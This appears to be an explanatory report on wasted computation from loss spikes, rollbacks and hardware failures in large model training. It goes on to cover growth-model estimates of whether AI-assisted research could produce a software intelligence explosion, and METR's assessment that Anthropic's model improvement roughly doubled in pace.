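z = (loss − recent median) / usual fluctuation

The recent median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. The usual fluctuation is the typical distance of the loss from that median, scaled to equal the standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. A spike begins when the loss is more than 5 times the usual fluctuation above the median, and ends once it has stayed below 2 times for three steps. In one small spike, the largest model's loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unharmed. That jump was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which must have been about 0.012. Any loss above about 0.95 would therefore have counted as a spike.

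In the table below, "kept" spikes occurred in the steps that led to the finished model, and "discarded" spikes occurred on branches the team later abandoned. A resumption counts as a rollback only if it goes back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints.

| Model | Steps in final run | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
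|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| 375B (mixture of experts), phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
| 375B (mixture of experts), phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

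Training the 375-billion-parameter flagship model required 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps. Between the run's two phases, the team changed the mix of training text and reset the optimiser's running averages.

Most spikes did no lasting harm. Half of those in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The team had learned to leave such spikes alone while training the 70-billion-parameter model described in *K2-V2* (2025), where it rolled back only for wide spikes because these sometimes made the model worse at benchmark tasks. *K2-V2* doesn't report the number of rollbacks, but it shows that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate was still high. For the newer models, the team held the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining, except in the 0.9B run. Only 43% to 67% of the spikes in the constant-rate runs came in the first 40%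 of training, compared with 91% in the 0.9B run. The team suspects that the constant learning rate caused spikes to continue later in training.

### Stuck near step 199,500

A monitoring program checks the flagship's recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them, the program relaunches the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble, so brief spikes don't trigger a relaunch. Engineers can also manually roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint.

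An earlier warning of a spike would save training steps, but the team found almost none. Unusually large gradients predicted a spike only in the ten steps before it began, and those gradients may already have been part of the spike.

Late in the first phase, near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and soon spiked again. Over ten resumptions, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The team then restarted from step 196,000, and this run passed the same point without a spike. If it used the same data, the fault was probably already in the parameters or optimiser state saved at step 199,500. This would fit the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which particular batches merely triggered spikes.

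New spikes soon appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that point. Forty attempts of about 20 steps each add up to only 800 steps, but that total doesn't include the time spent stopping the run and reloading the model, whose finished weights alone take up 758 gigabytes.

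The team deliberately let the monitor retry the same checkpoint forever, because an engineer can see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is bad.

### How much computation was wasted

*K2-Horizon* gives the number of rollbacks and the deepest one in each phase, but no total of discarded steps. The figures still set limits. At the low end, every rollback except the deepest in each phase went back only 250 steps:

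4,217 + 28 × 250 + 3,761 + 10 × 250 = 17,478 steps, or about 4% of the final run

At the high end, every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its phase:

29 × 4,217 + 11 × 3,761 = 163,664 steps, or about 36% of the final run

The team describes three rollbacks in enough detail to estimate that they went back about 500, 2,500 and 3,500 steps. If these were typical, rollbacks wasted about 20% of the final run. But these were unusually bad cases, so the true figure is more likely between 4% and 20%. Anyone could calculate the actual figure from the public logs.

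The estimate is tighter for the flagship's next stage. After pretraining, the team trained it for another 57,000 steps on longer, more carefully chosen texts, mostly at lower learning rates. Three rollbacks discarded between 2,127 and 3,126 of those steps, or 3.7% to 5.5%. The run also restarted 30 times from the latest checkpoint, losing up to 250 steps each time. Together, the restarts may have wasted more steps than the rollbacks did, though some of the restarts probably followed hardware faults.

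By the same calculation, four of the five smaller models lost about 3% or less of their pretraining. The fifth, the 7B model, could have lost far more, because it had 43 rollbacks and the deepest alone discarded 2% of the run.

These percentages compare the wasted steps with the final run. To find out what a cure would be worth, let f be the wasted share of all the computation, including the discarded part. If a run uses C operations, only (1 − f)C of them contribute to the finished model. Without the waste, (1 − f)C operations would produce the same model, so the run would be

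C / ((1 − f)C) = 1 / (1 − f)

times as efficient. For the flagship, 17,478 wasted steps out of 467,478 in total give f = 3.7% and a gain of 1.04 times. With 163,664 out of 613,664, f is 26.7% and the gain is 1.36 times.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 1.04-fold gain equals about eight days of ordinary progress, and a 1.36-fold gain equals about nine weeks. The team could make this gain only once, because no waste would then be left to remove.

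### Losses from faulty hardware

Machine failures can waste as much computation as unstable training. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) says that a single machine fails about once a year, so a job running on 16,000 of them would see about 44 failures a day. Because the machines work in lockstep, any one failure stops them all. Meta's Llama 3 run, with 405 billion parameters and 16,000 chips, had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software recovered from 99% of them automatically. If each failure stopped the run for ten minutes, the run would still lose about 5% of its time.

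The company Reflection measured such losses directly while training its 501-billion-parameter model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), goodput, roughly the share of time spent on useful training, averaged 77.0% over 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. It rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after engineers fixed the infrastructure, which made the same chips 1.26 times as productive. The K2 flagship could not have gained as much from eliminating rollbacks unless most of them went back very far in training.

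Checkpoints limit the damage from both kinds of failure, but saving them takes time. Foreman reports that saving a 20-billion-parameter model stopped training for 23.6 seconds. Copying the data to memory first and writing it to disk in the background cut the pause to 5.4 seconds. However, the first version of this method competed with the training traffic on the same network and brought down the whole job.

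### Are larger models less stable?

Hardware failures grow with the number of machines almost by definition. Loss spikes increased less consistently with model size across the six K2 models. The flagship was the least stable per step, but the 7B model needed 43 rollbacks and the 32B model only 13, although both trained on the same text in the same order.

The 7B model's peak learning rate was twice the 32B model's, which may have contributed to its instability. But the 3.7B and 36B models had even higher learning rates and needed only one and five rollbacks, respectively. Those two models were trained on the text in a different order, so the 7B model's instability may have come from a combination of its settings and its data. The team does not explain it.

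Steps also differed in size between the models, at 34 million tokens for the flagship and 20 million for the 7B model. The flagship had 2.6 rollbacks per trillion tokens and the 7B model had 2.0. In its second phase, the flagship had only 1.4, which made it more stable than the 7B model by this measure. Its size and architecture had not changed between the phases, so the improvement must have come from the new data, the optimiser reset or something else about the later stage of training.

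The flagship also lacked a safeguard used in the four models from 3.7B to 36B. After RMSNorm, a single entry in a list of numbers can still be as large as the square root of the list's length, which is about 78 for the flagship's lists of 6,144 numbers. In the other four models, the team split each list into groups and normalised each group separately. The 32B model's groups have 1,280 numbers, so no entry can exceed about 36. The team says this substantially improved stability but gives no figures. Some of the instability that seems to come from the flagship's size may therefore come from the lack of this safeguard.

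Older runs don't show a simple trend either. *COPUS* (2026) notes that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. Each time, engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. PaLM needed fewer interventions than the smaller K2 flagship did years later, though the two teams used different designs and different rules for when to intervene.

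Argonne's experience is better evidence that size affects stability. Foreman reports that two 2-billion-parameter models finished training and two 20-billion-parameter models were progressing. The 80-billion-parameter version failed within 14 steps under each of three optimisers, with settings chosen by short test runs. The gradient became infinite one step before the loss did. Because all three optimisers failed in much the same way, Foreman blames the limited precision of BF16 arithmetic in such a wide model rather than the settings. One of these failed runs used about 6,100 node-hours (about half a day on 512 machines) and produced 14 steps of training.

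### Do failures run out?

Engineers can prevent some failures permanently. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to text with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout the model's context. A filter that removes such text should prevent the same spikes in every later run.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a conversation with the team, describes how engineers investigated several bugs with seemingly unrelated symptoms. They voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a fault in a simple summation in PyTorch, the widely used software library that the training code relied on. Most users never run that part of the library. Fixing the fault removed all the symptoms.

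The team also saw hardware failures become rarer as it gained experience with a new generation of machines. If most failures become rarer with experience, a laboratory that keeps fixing them will eventually have training runs with few failures, and other laboratories can copy many of the fixes.

Some evidence also supports the gloomier view that Dwarkesh Patel heard, that each larger scale brings new failures. The K2 team had trained a 70-billion-parameter model and built a monitor for it, yet its next flagship model had spikes throughout training. DeepSeek got V4's attention scores under control, then had trouble with the model's expert layers. The GPT-4.5 team thought it very unlikely that any large run would start without bugs. The team usually started runs with many known problems unsolved, because solving them all first would have taken too long.

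Patel's contact described a related danger in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*. A laboratory improves its recipe by combining many compute multipliers, and each change may carry a small bug that biases the results. Biases too small to notice in individual tests can add up in the full recipe, so even well-tested improvements can fail when combined.

Both views can be right if we distinguish repeating a training run from doing a larger one. According to Deciphr AI, retraining a model like GPT-4 became much more manageable with experience, whereas GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. If a model's size and design stay fixed, new failures seem to stop appearing eventually. A company that keeps changing both will keep meeting new failures, and much of its stability work will go into keeping the wasted share f from rising.

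### Higher learning rates

The savings discussed so far are for runs that eventually succeeded. Stability may help more if it lets researchers use settings or designs that would otherwise fail. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *KiteNorm*.

The original Transformer normalised the sum x + F(x), where x is a layer's input and F is its computation. Most current Transformers normalise only the input to F, and their deep layers contribute little. The original design, called post-norm, avoids this weakness, but it also normalises the residual path, so the gradient shrinks layer by layer if the sums grow too large.

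KiteNorm keeps the sums small by multiplying F's output by 1/(2L), where L is the number of layers. In a 16-layer model, this shrinks each addition to 1/32 of its size. KiteNorm also adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the variance of a sum exceeds 1. In a 96-layer model with a high learning rate, training diverged late in the run without this penalty and stayed stable with it.

Trochelmann and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models at five learning rates, both with KiteNorm and with the usual arrangement. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on text the models had not seen.

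| Learning rate | KiteNorm | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17.39 | 16.04 |
| 0.0005 | 15.34 | 15.46 |
| 0.001 | 14.93 | 16.00 |
| 0.002 | 15.09 | 15.73 |
| 0.005 | 16.05 | diverged |

KiteNorm was clearly worse than the usual arrangement at the lowest learning rate. Its best result came at 0.001, where the usual arrangement already had loss spikes. The best KiteNorm model had a perplexity of 14.93, compared with 15.46 for the best model with the usual arrangement, a difference of about 0.035 in the loss. A laboratory that could train only at the lowest rate would have rejected the better design.

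At a learning rate of 0.005, the ordinary model diverged and KiteNorm didn't, but KiteNorm's result was still worse than the ordinary model's best, so tolerating a high learning rate isn't valuable in itself. The experiments also stop at 1.3 billion parameters, and KiteNorm's lead in loss narrowed as the models became deeper. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds at the flagship's size.

As with any better method, this would be a one-off gain unless it made further discoveries easier.

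### Rehearsals, staff and larger models

Developers also spend time trying to prevent failures before a run begins. OpenAI's team started work on GPT-4.5 about a year before training it and carried out trial runs to reduce the risk. Trial runs use computation and postpone the main run, but records of rollbacks don't include them. Argonne runs a smaller test of a few hundred steps to find the highest safe learning rate. The 80-billion-parameter failures show that even a test like this can mislead.

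Researchers need fewer trial runs if small runs reliably predict large ones. Four of the K2 models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, had nearly the same loss curve once the team divided each model's loss by its final value. If the next model follows the same pattern, the team can compare its loss with a known curve and skip some of the trial runs. The 7B model followed the curve despite its 43 rollbacks, so rollbacks can keep even an unstable run on the predicted curve, though they require extra computation.

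Stable training runs free up staff as well as chips. At OpenAI, engineers watched GPT-4.5's training signals for signs of trouble, which the team compared to reading tea leaves. Software can take over some of this work. Foreman describes a training run that stopped producing output after 37 steps on a Friday evening in May 2026. After 30 minutes, a program stopped the run, replaced a machine and restarted it, and the second attempt reached step 296 with nobody present. But the program replaced the machine without identifying which one was at fault. An expert still has to decide how far to roll back a run or whether to change the training recipe, and in most laboratories the same experts would otherwise be developing new methods.

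The largest benefit of stability may be that a company can attempt a bigger model at all. Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model had no usable checkpoint after its failures, so all the computation was wasted. In that case f is 1, and the formula 1/(1 − f) can't express the benefit of having the model as a finite saving. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to spread training over several clusters of machines and change how its software stored the state of the run. The team expected to need more changes of this kind before it could scale up another tenfold.

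Whether a bigger run is worth attempting depends on what else is scarce. The GPT-4.5 team said that computation no longer limited its best models and that it now needed methods that learn more from the same data. A rollback normally replays text the model has already seen, so it wastes computing time but doesn't use up fresh data. For such a lab, steadier training would shorten the run but wouldn't help the model learn more from the same data.

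## What happens when a training gain is fed back into the loop?

A laboratory that wastes less of a training run gets a better model from the same chips. It then uses that model in its research, so a single saving could affect how quickly later improvements arrive. Economists' growth models can be used to roughly estimate this effect. The estimate depends mainly on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

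### A growth model with one exponent

Let A be software efficiency, the product of all the compute multipliers a laboratory has accumulated since some starting date. Suppose that

growth rate of A = k × A^φ

The constant k covers everything outside the loop, such as the number of chips and human researchers, which the model holds fixed. The exponent φ is the net result of two opposing effects. When A is higher, better AI assistants speed up research, but researchers have also used up more of the easy improvements, so the next one takes more work.

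If φ is below zero, the difficulty outweighs the help, and each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. If φ is zero, the effects cancel and A grows by the same factor every year. If φ is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the formula makes A infinite at a finite date. Real software would reach some limit before then, so the formula can hold only for a while.

Suppose a stability fix multiplies A by 1.2, once. The growth rate is then multiplied by 1.2^φ. The table compares a lab that gets this gain with one that doesn't. The lab without the gain starts at A = 1, with a growth rate that would multiply A by six in a year if the rate stayed constant.

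| φ | Growth rate just after the gain | A after one year, without the gain | A after one year, with the gain | Lead after one year | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 5.3% slower | 4.2 | 4.7 | 13% | 38 days |
| 0 | unchanged | 6.0 | 7.2 | 20% | 37 days |
| 0.3 | 5.6% faster | 13.1 | 19.7 | 50% | 36 days |

The head start in time hardly depends on φ and never grows. The growth rate in this model depends only on A, so the laboratory without the gain follows the same path as the other one, a little later. It needs 36 to 38 days to raise A from 1 to 1.2, and it reaches every later milestone that many days behind. φ does affect how large a difference in efficiency those days correspond to. When progress keeps speeding up, that difference keeps growing, so the gain can compound in efficiency even though it is one-off in time.

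For φ = 0, the head start is ln 1.2 / ln 6, or 0.102 years (about 37 days). The sixfold annual rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, and other estimates differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists annual factors of 1.5 for pretraining at small scale, 2.5 for pretraining at frontier scale, and 3.5 or 10 for all of training. A gain of 1.2 gives a head start of 164 days at the lowest of these rates and 29 days at the highest, because a faster-moving field would reach the same gain sooner.

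### Which exponent fits the evidence?

Most of the literature uses a different parameter, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine it with a second parameter, p, which describes what happens if a laboratory suddenly doubles its research labour. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of 2^p. In their model, AI does all the research and the amount of research labour is proportional to A, which gives

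φ = p × (1 − 1/r)

So φ is above zero exactly when r is above 1. They set p at 0.3 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and because half the contribution to research comes from computing. Their median for r is 1.2, which makes φ 0.05, so efficiency would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled.

Davidson and Houlden reach the value of 1.2 by adjusting a measurement from computer vision five times. In that field, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure because efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns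 tend to worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are about as large as the original measurement, and the final range is 0.4 to 3.6.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other estimates and adds a new one, based mainly on how quickly the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed test score has fallen. The last two columns below apply p = 0.3 to each estimate.

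| Evidence | Central r | Range | φ | Growth rate after a gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.06 | 1.1% slower |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.02 | 0.4% faster |
| Computer vision, adjusted (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.05 | 0.9% faster |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.06 | 1.1% faster |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.14 | 2.6% faster |

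The effects on the growth rate are small, and most of the ranges include both a speedup and a slowdown. The choice of units adds more uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of parallel AI workers that would be equally useful, and count a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings on that scale. A 1.2-fold training gain would then count as 1.44-fold and raise the growth rate by 1.8% instead of 0.9%.

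These figures also assume that the gain uses up easy improvements as any other advance would. That may be wrong if the laboratory merely stops wasting computation, because its assistants would get better but the next idea would be no harder to find. In Davidson and Houlden's model, only the benefit of better assistants would then apply, and a 1.2-fold gain would raise the growth rate by a factor of 1.2^0.3, or 5.6%, even if φ were zero. In that case the increase would last, so the lead would keep widening in calendar time as well. For a 1.04-fold saving, the low estimate for the K2 flagship, the increase would be 1.2%.

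People still do much of the research, so the feedback is weaker than in a model of fully automated research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 60% of that threshold, though they think the feedback is getting stronger. φ is therefore still below zero. AI progress can accelerate anyway because laboratories keep adding chips and staff, which raises k.

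Tadepalli objects to measuring research with a single number. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks that AI already does. Without new capabilities, the tasks that humans still have to do limit overall progress. Efficiency also has to improve, because a fixed supply of computing leaves less for each task as AI takes on more of them.

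In Tadepalli's simulations, capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of draws. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. Stable training directly produces a more capable model, so it may help most with capability, where the need is smaller. But a laboratory can also use a training gain to make models that need less computing to run. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency cuts the computing needed to run a model by a factor of √2, so a 1.2-fold gain in training efficiency would let the same chips run about 10% more copies. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether training or experiments would become a bottleneck.

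Even a strong feedback effect may not last if the improvement has a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". If low-level code uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency. The savings from eliminating rollbacks have a similarly low ceiling.

### Faster cycles and retraining

Steadier training can also speed up the loop by shortening each cycle, even if A stays the same. Suppose a cycle takes six months and includes a three-month training run that loses 10% of its time to rollbacks and restarts. Without those losses, the run takes 2.7 months and the cycle takes 5.7, so the laboratory completes about 5% more cycles in the same time (6 / 5.7 ≈ 1.05).

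If researchers need each new model before they can take the next step, each cycle brings a fixed improvement and progress becomes permanently 5% faster. If they produce ideas at a steady monthly rate regardless of the cycle, each model comes out nine days earlier, which is a one-off gain. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since researchers keep working while a model trains.

Training time would matter more if AI research became very fast. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software on a fixed supply of chips. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would slow this acceleration without stopping it. He was examining the objection that if the best models still took three months to train, progress could never go much faster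 than that.

His argument starts from an estimate that software must double roughly five times before the pace of progress doubles, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. In the growth model this number is 1/φ, so φ would be 0.2. Davidson and Houlden also use five in part of their paper, although their own medians for p and r imply 20.

To double the pace of the whole loop, a laboratory has to halve its training time as well as its research time. It can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining would raise the number to two, and acceleration would take twice as long.

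A stability fix could provide part of the extra doubling in efficiency. If instability wastes 10% of a run, removing that waste shortens the run as much as 0.15 of a doubling would. But the laboratory can remove it only once, while Davidson's analysis requires training time to halve every time the pace of progress doubles.

Davidson also built a simple simulation in which retraining has a much larger effect. In it, a laboratory has just automated its research with a model that took 100 days to train. The laboratory splits the computing power used for that run equally between finding better algorithms and continuously retraining the model. In the comparison case, better algorithms improve the AI instantly, so all the computing power goes to research. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in the formula, which marks the end of the explosion.

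| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. The simple argument gave an increase of only 20% because it assumes the laboratory has been shortening its runs all along. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly while runs are still long.

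The difference between the two retraining columns gives a rough idea of how much time stable training could save. In the middle row, cutting the first run by 70 days saves six months. If the effect is proportional, cutting that run from 100 days to 90 would save a little under a month out of 16, or about 5%. A fixed delay would also matter more as runs got shorter, since losing nine days adds 10% to a 90-day run but 30% to a 30-day run.

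Both versions assume that a laboratory can spread training over enough chips to finish it quickly. If it can't, Davidson expects a much larger slowdown. On the other hand, he leaves out that laboratories can reduce a model's running costs or improve the tools around it without retraining from scratch. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their larger model, with uncertain values for every parameter, the results barely changed. The chance of at least three years' progress within one year was 57% in one version and 56% in the other. Retraining slows deceleration as well as acceleration in their model, because laboratories can lengthen runs again when progress slows.

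### Is computing for experiments the bottleneck?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even millions of AI researchers might make little progress if they had to queue for the same computers. How much this limit matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing, and a laboratory shifts its budget to keep costs down. If σ is 0.5, computing per researcher rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If σ is 2, it rises by a factor of 2^2, or 4.

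The usual formula sets both computing, K, and research labour, L, to 1 today and gives them equal weight:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

With computing fixed, more labour gives these results:

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
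| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the fixed input caps output, however much labour is added. Sceptics at Epoch AI point to American manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI labour could speed it up only about sixfold.

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) disputes the comparison with manufacturing. Studies of manufacturing typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without considering how clever or fast they are. Researchers can learn from a smaller experiment or stop a bad one early, which has no equivalent in a factory. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible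 and puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1, a range in which computing would do little to hold back progress in the early stages. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They estimated staff numbers, wages, computing use and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, which gave 27 observations. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted towards it strongly enough to give an estimated σ of 2.58.

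Their other calculation used the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of total research computing. Those runs had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as if labour could not replace large experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

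The choice between these calculations matters because better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of a given quality. But the effective compute of its largest run also doubles, so a test at a given fraction of that run's scale still uses the same share of the chips.

The data can't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu knew how computing was split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that split to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Davidson adds that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has fallen over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. He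 argues that if such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues against low values of σ. Suppose AI companies had their present staff but only one person with an abacus to do the computing. The formula that limits the gain from extra labour to a factor of four would also limit the gain from extra computing to a factor of four, so replacing the abacus with modern chips would barely help. The comment adds that computing for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and parallel labour by only three or four. Research has thus kept progressing through an enormous change in the mix of inputs, but that change was towards more computing per researcher, and automation would shift the mix the other way.

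*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, one later reply, points out that σ describes how inputs combine within a single period. An explosion depends on feedback over time, because better algorithms make the same chips more useful in the next period. This is a fair correction, but if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, the bottleneck remains, because better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them.

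A lack of computing can prevent acceleration even when it sets no hard ceiling. According to an automated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing may account for about two-thirds of research input, with σ at 1. If computing is fixed, doubling labour then multiplies total research input by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The effective returns fall about threefold, to below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, raising the weight of computing from a half to two-thirds, with the difficulty of new ideas unchanged, moves φ from 0.05 to −0.05, which turns a slow acceleration into a slowdown.

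*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on computing as mixed. The limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion is impossible with a fixed supply of chips if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

### Does stability free computing or use it up?

Stable training runs free up computing for experiments, but probably not much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If those runs lost a tenth of their computing to instability, preventing the loss would free 1% of the total and give experiments 1.1% more. With Davidson and Houlden's parameters, that would make research 0.3% faster. If experiments also lost a tenth of their computing, fixing both would make research more than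 3% faster.

Whitfill and Wu's split gives a very different answer. They used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training. Moving a tenth of training computing to experiments would then increase computing for experiments by 30% and speed up research by 8%. The two splits seem to differ because the 10% estimate includes only runs that produced a public model and treats all other training as experimental. That makes the 10% estimate the better guide to what a laboratory would save on a main run.

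Stability could also leave a laboratory with fewer large experiments. If the laboratory uses a more stable design to train a model 1.5 times as large, but its research computing stays the same, it can run a third fewer experiments at any given fraction of the main training run.

Testing the stability fixes may take even more computing. If a laboratory's research computing equals a third of the main run's, it can run about 333 tests at a thousandth of the main run's computing, but only three at a tenth. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson regards whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the whole debate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Nobody seems to have measured how often stability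 fixes help more at larger scales.

The evidence from known cases is mixed. Small models were enough to reproduce runaway attention scores and rounding failures that appear late in training, and the bound behind DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections came from a proof. In these cases, careful thinking or small tests replaced some large experiments, so more AI labour should help.

But DeepSeek found its routing fix while dealing with spikes in V4, and Argonne's short tests did not prevent the failures of its 80-billion-parameter model. Those failures came early in the run. Failures that appear only late in a full-size run would be the most expensive to study, because each test of a fix could cost almost as much as the run itself. Better algorithms would let a laboratory afford more of those tests only if it stopped making its largest models bigger.

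## Is AI progress already accelerating because AI helps with the research?

The best evidence on whether the loop is speeding up now comes from Anthropic, as growth models can't show this. Progress there is probably about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the speed-up, but for the role of AI they have to rely mainly on the judgement of METR, which examined the company's internal records in the autumn of 2026.

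### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

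Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try out the unreleased models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a bug so that a program passes its tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

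The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Epoch AI's method and adds Anthropic's own tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the external tests, so the link between the two sets is weak, and AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

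METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but its other estimates vary widely.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

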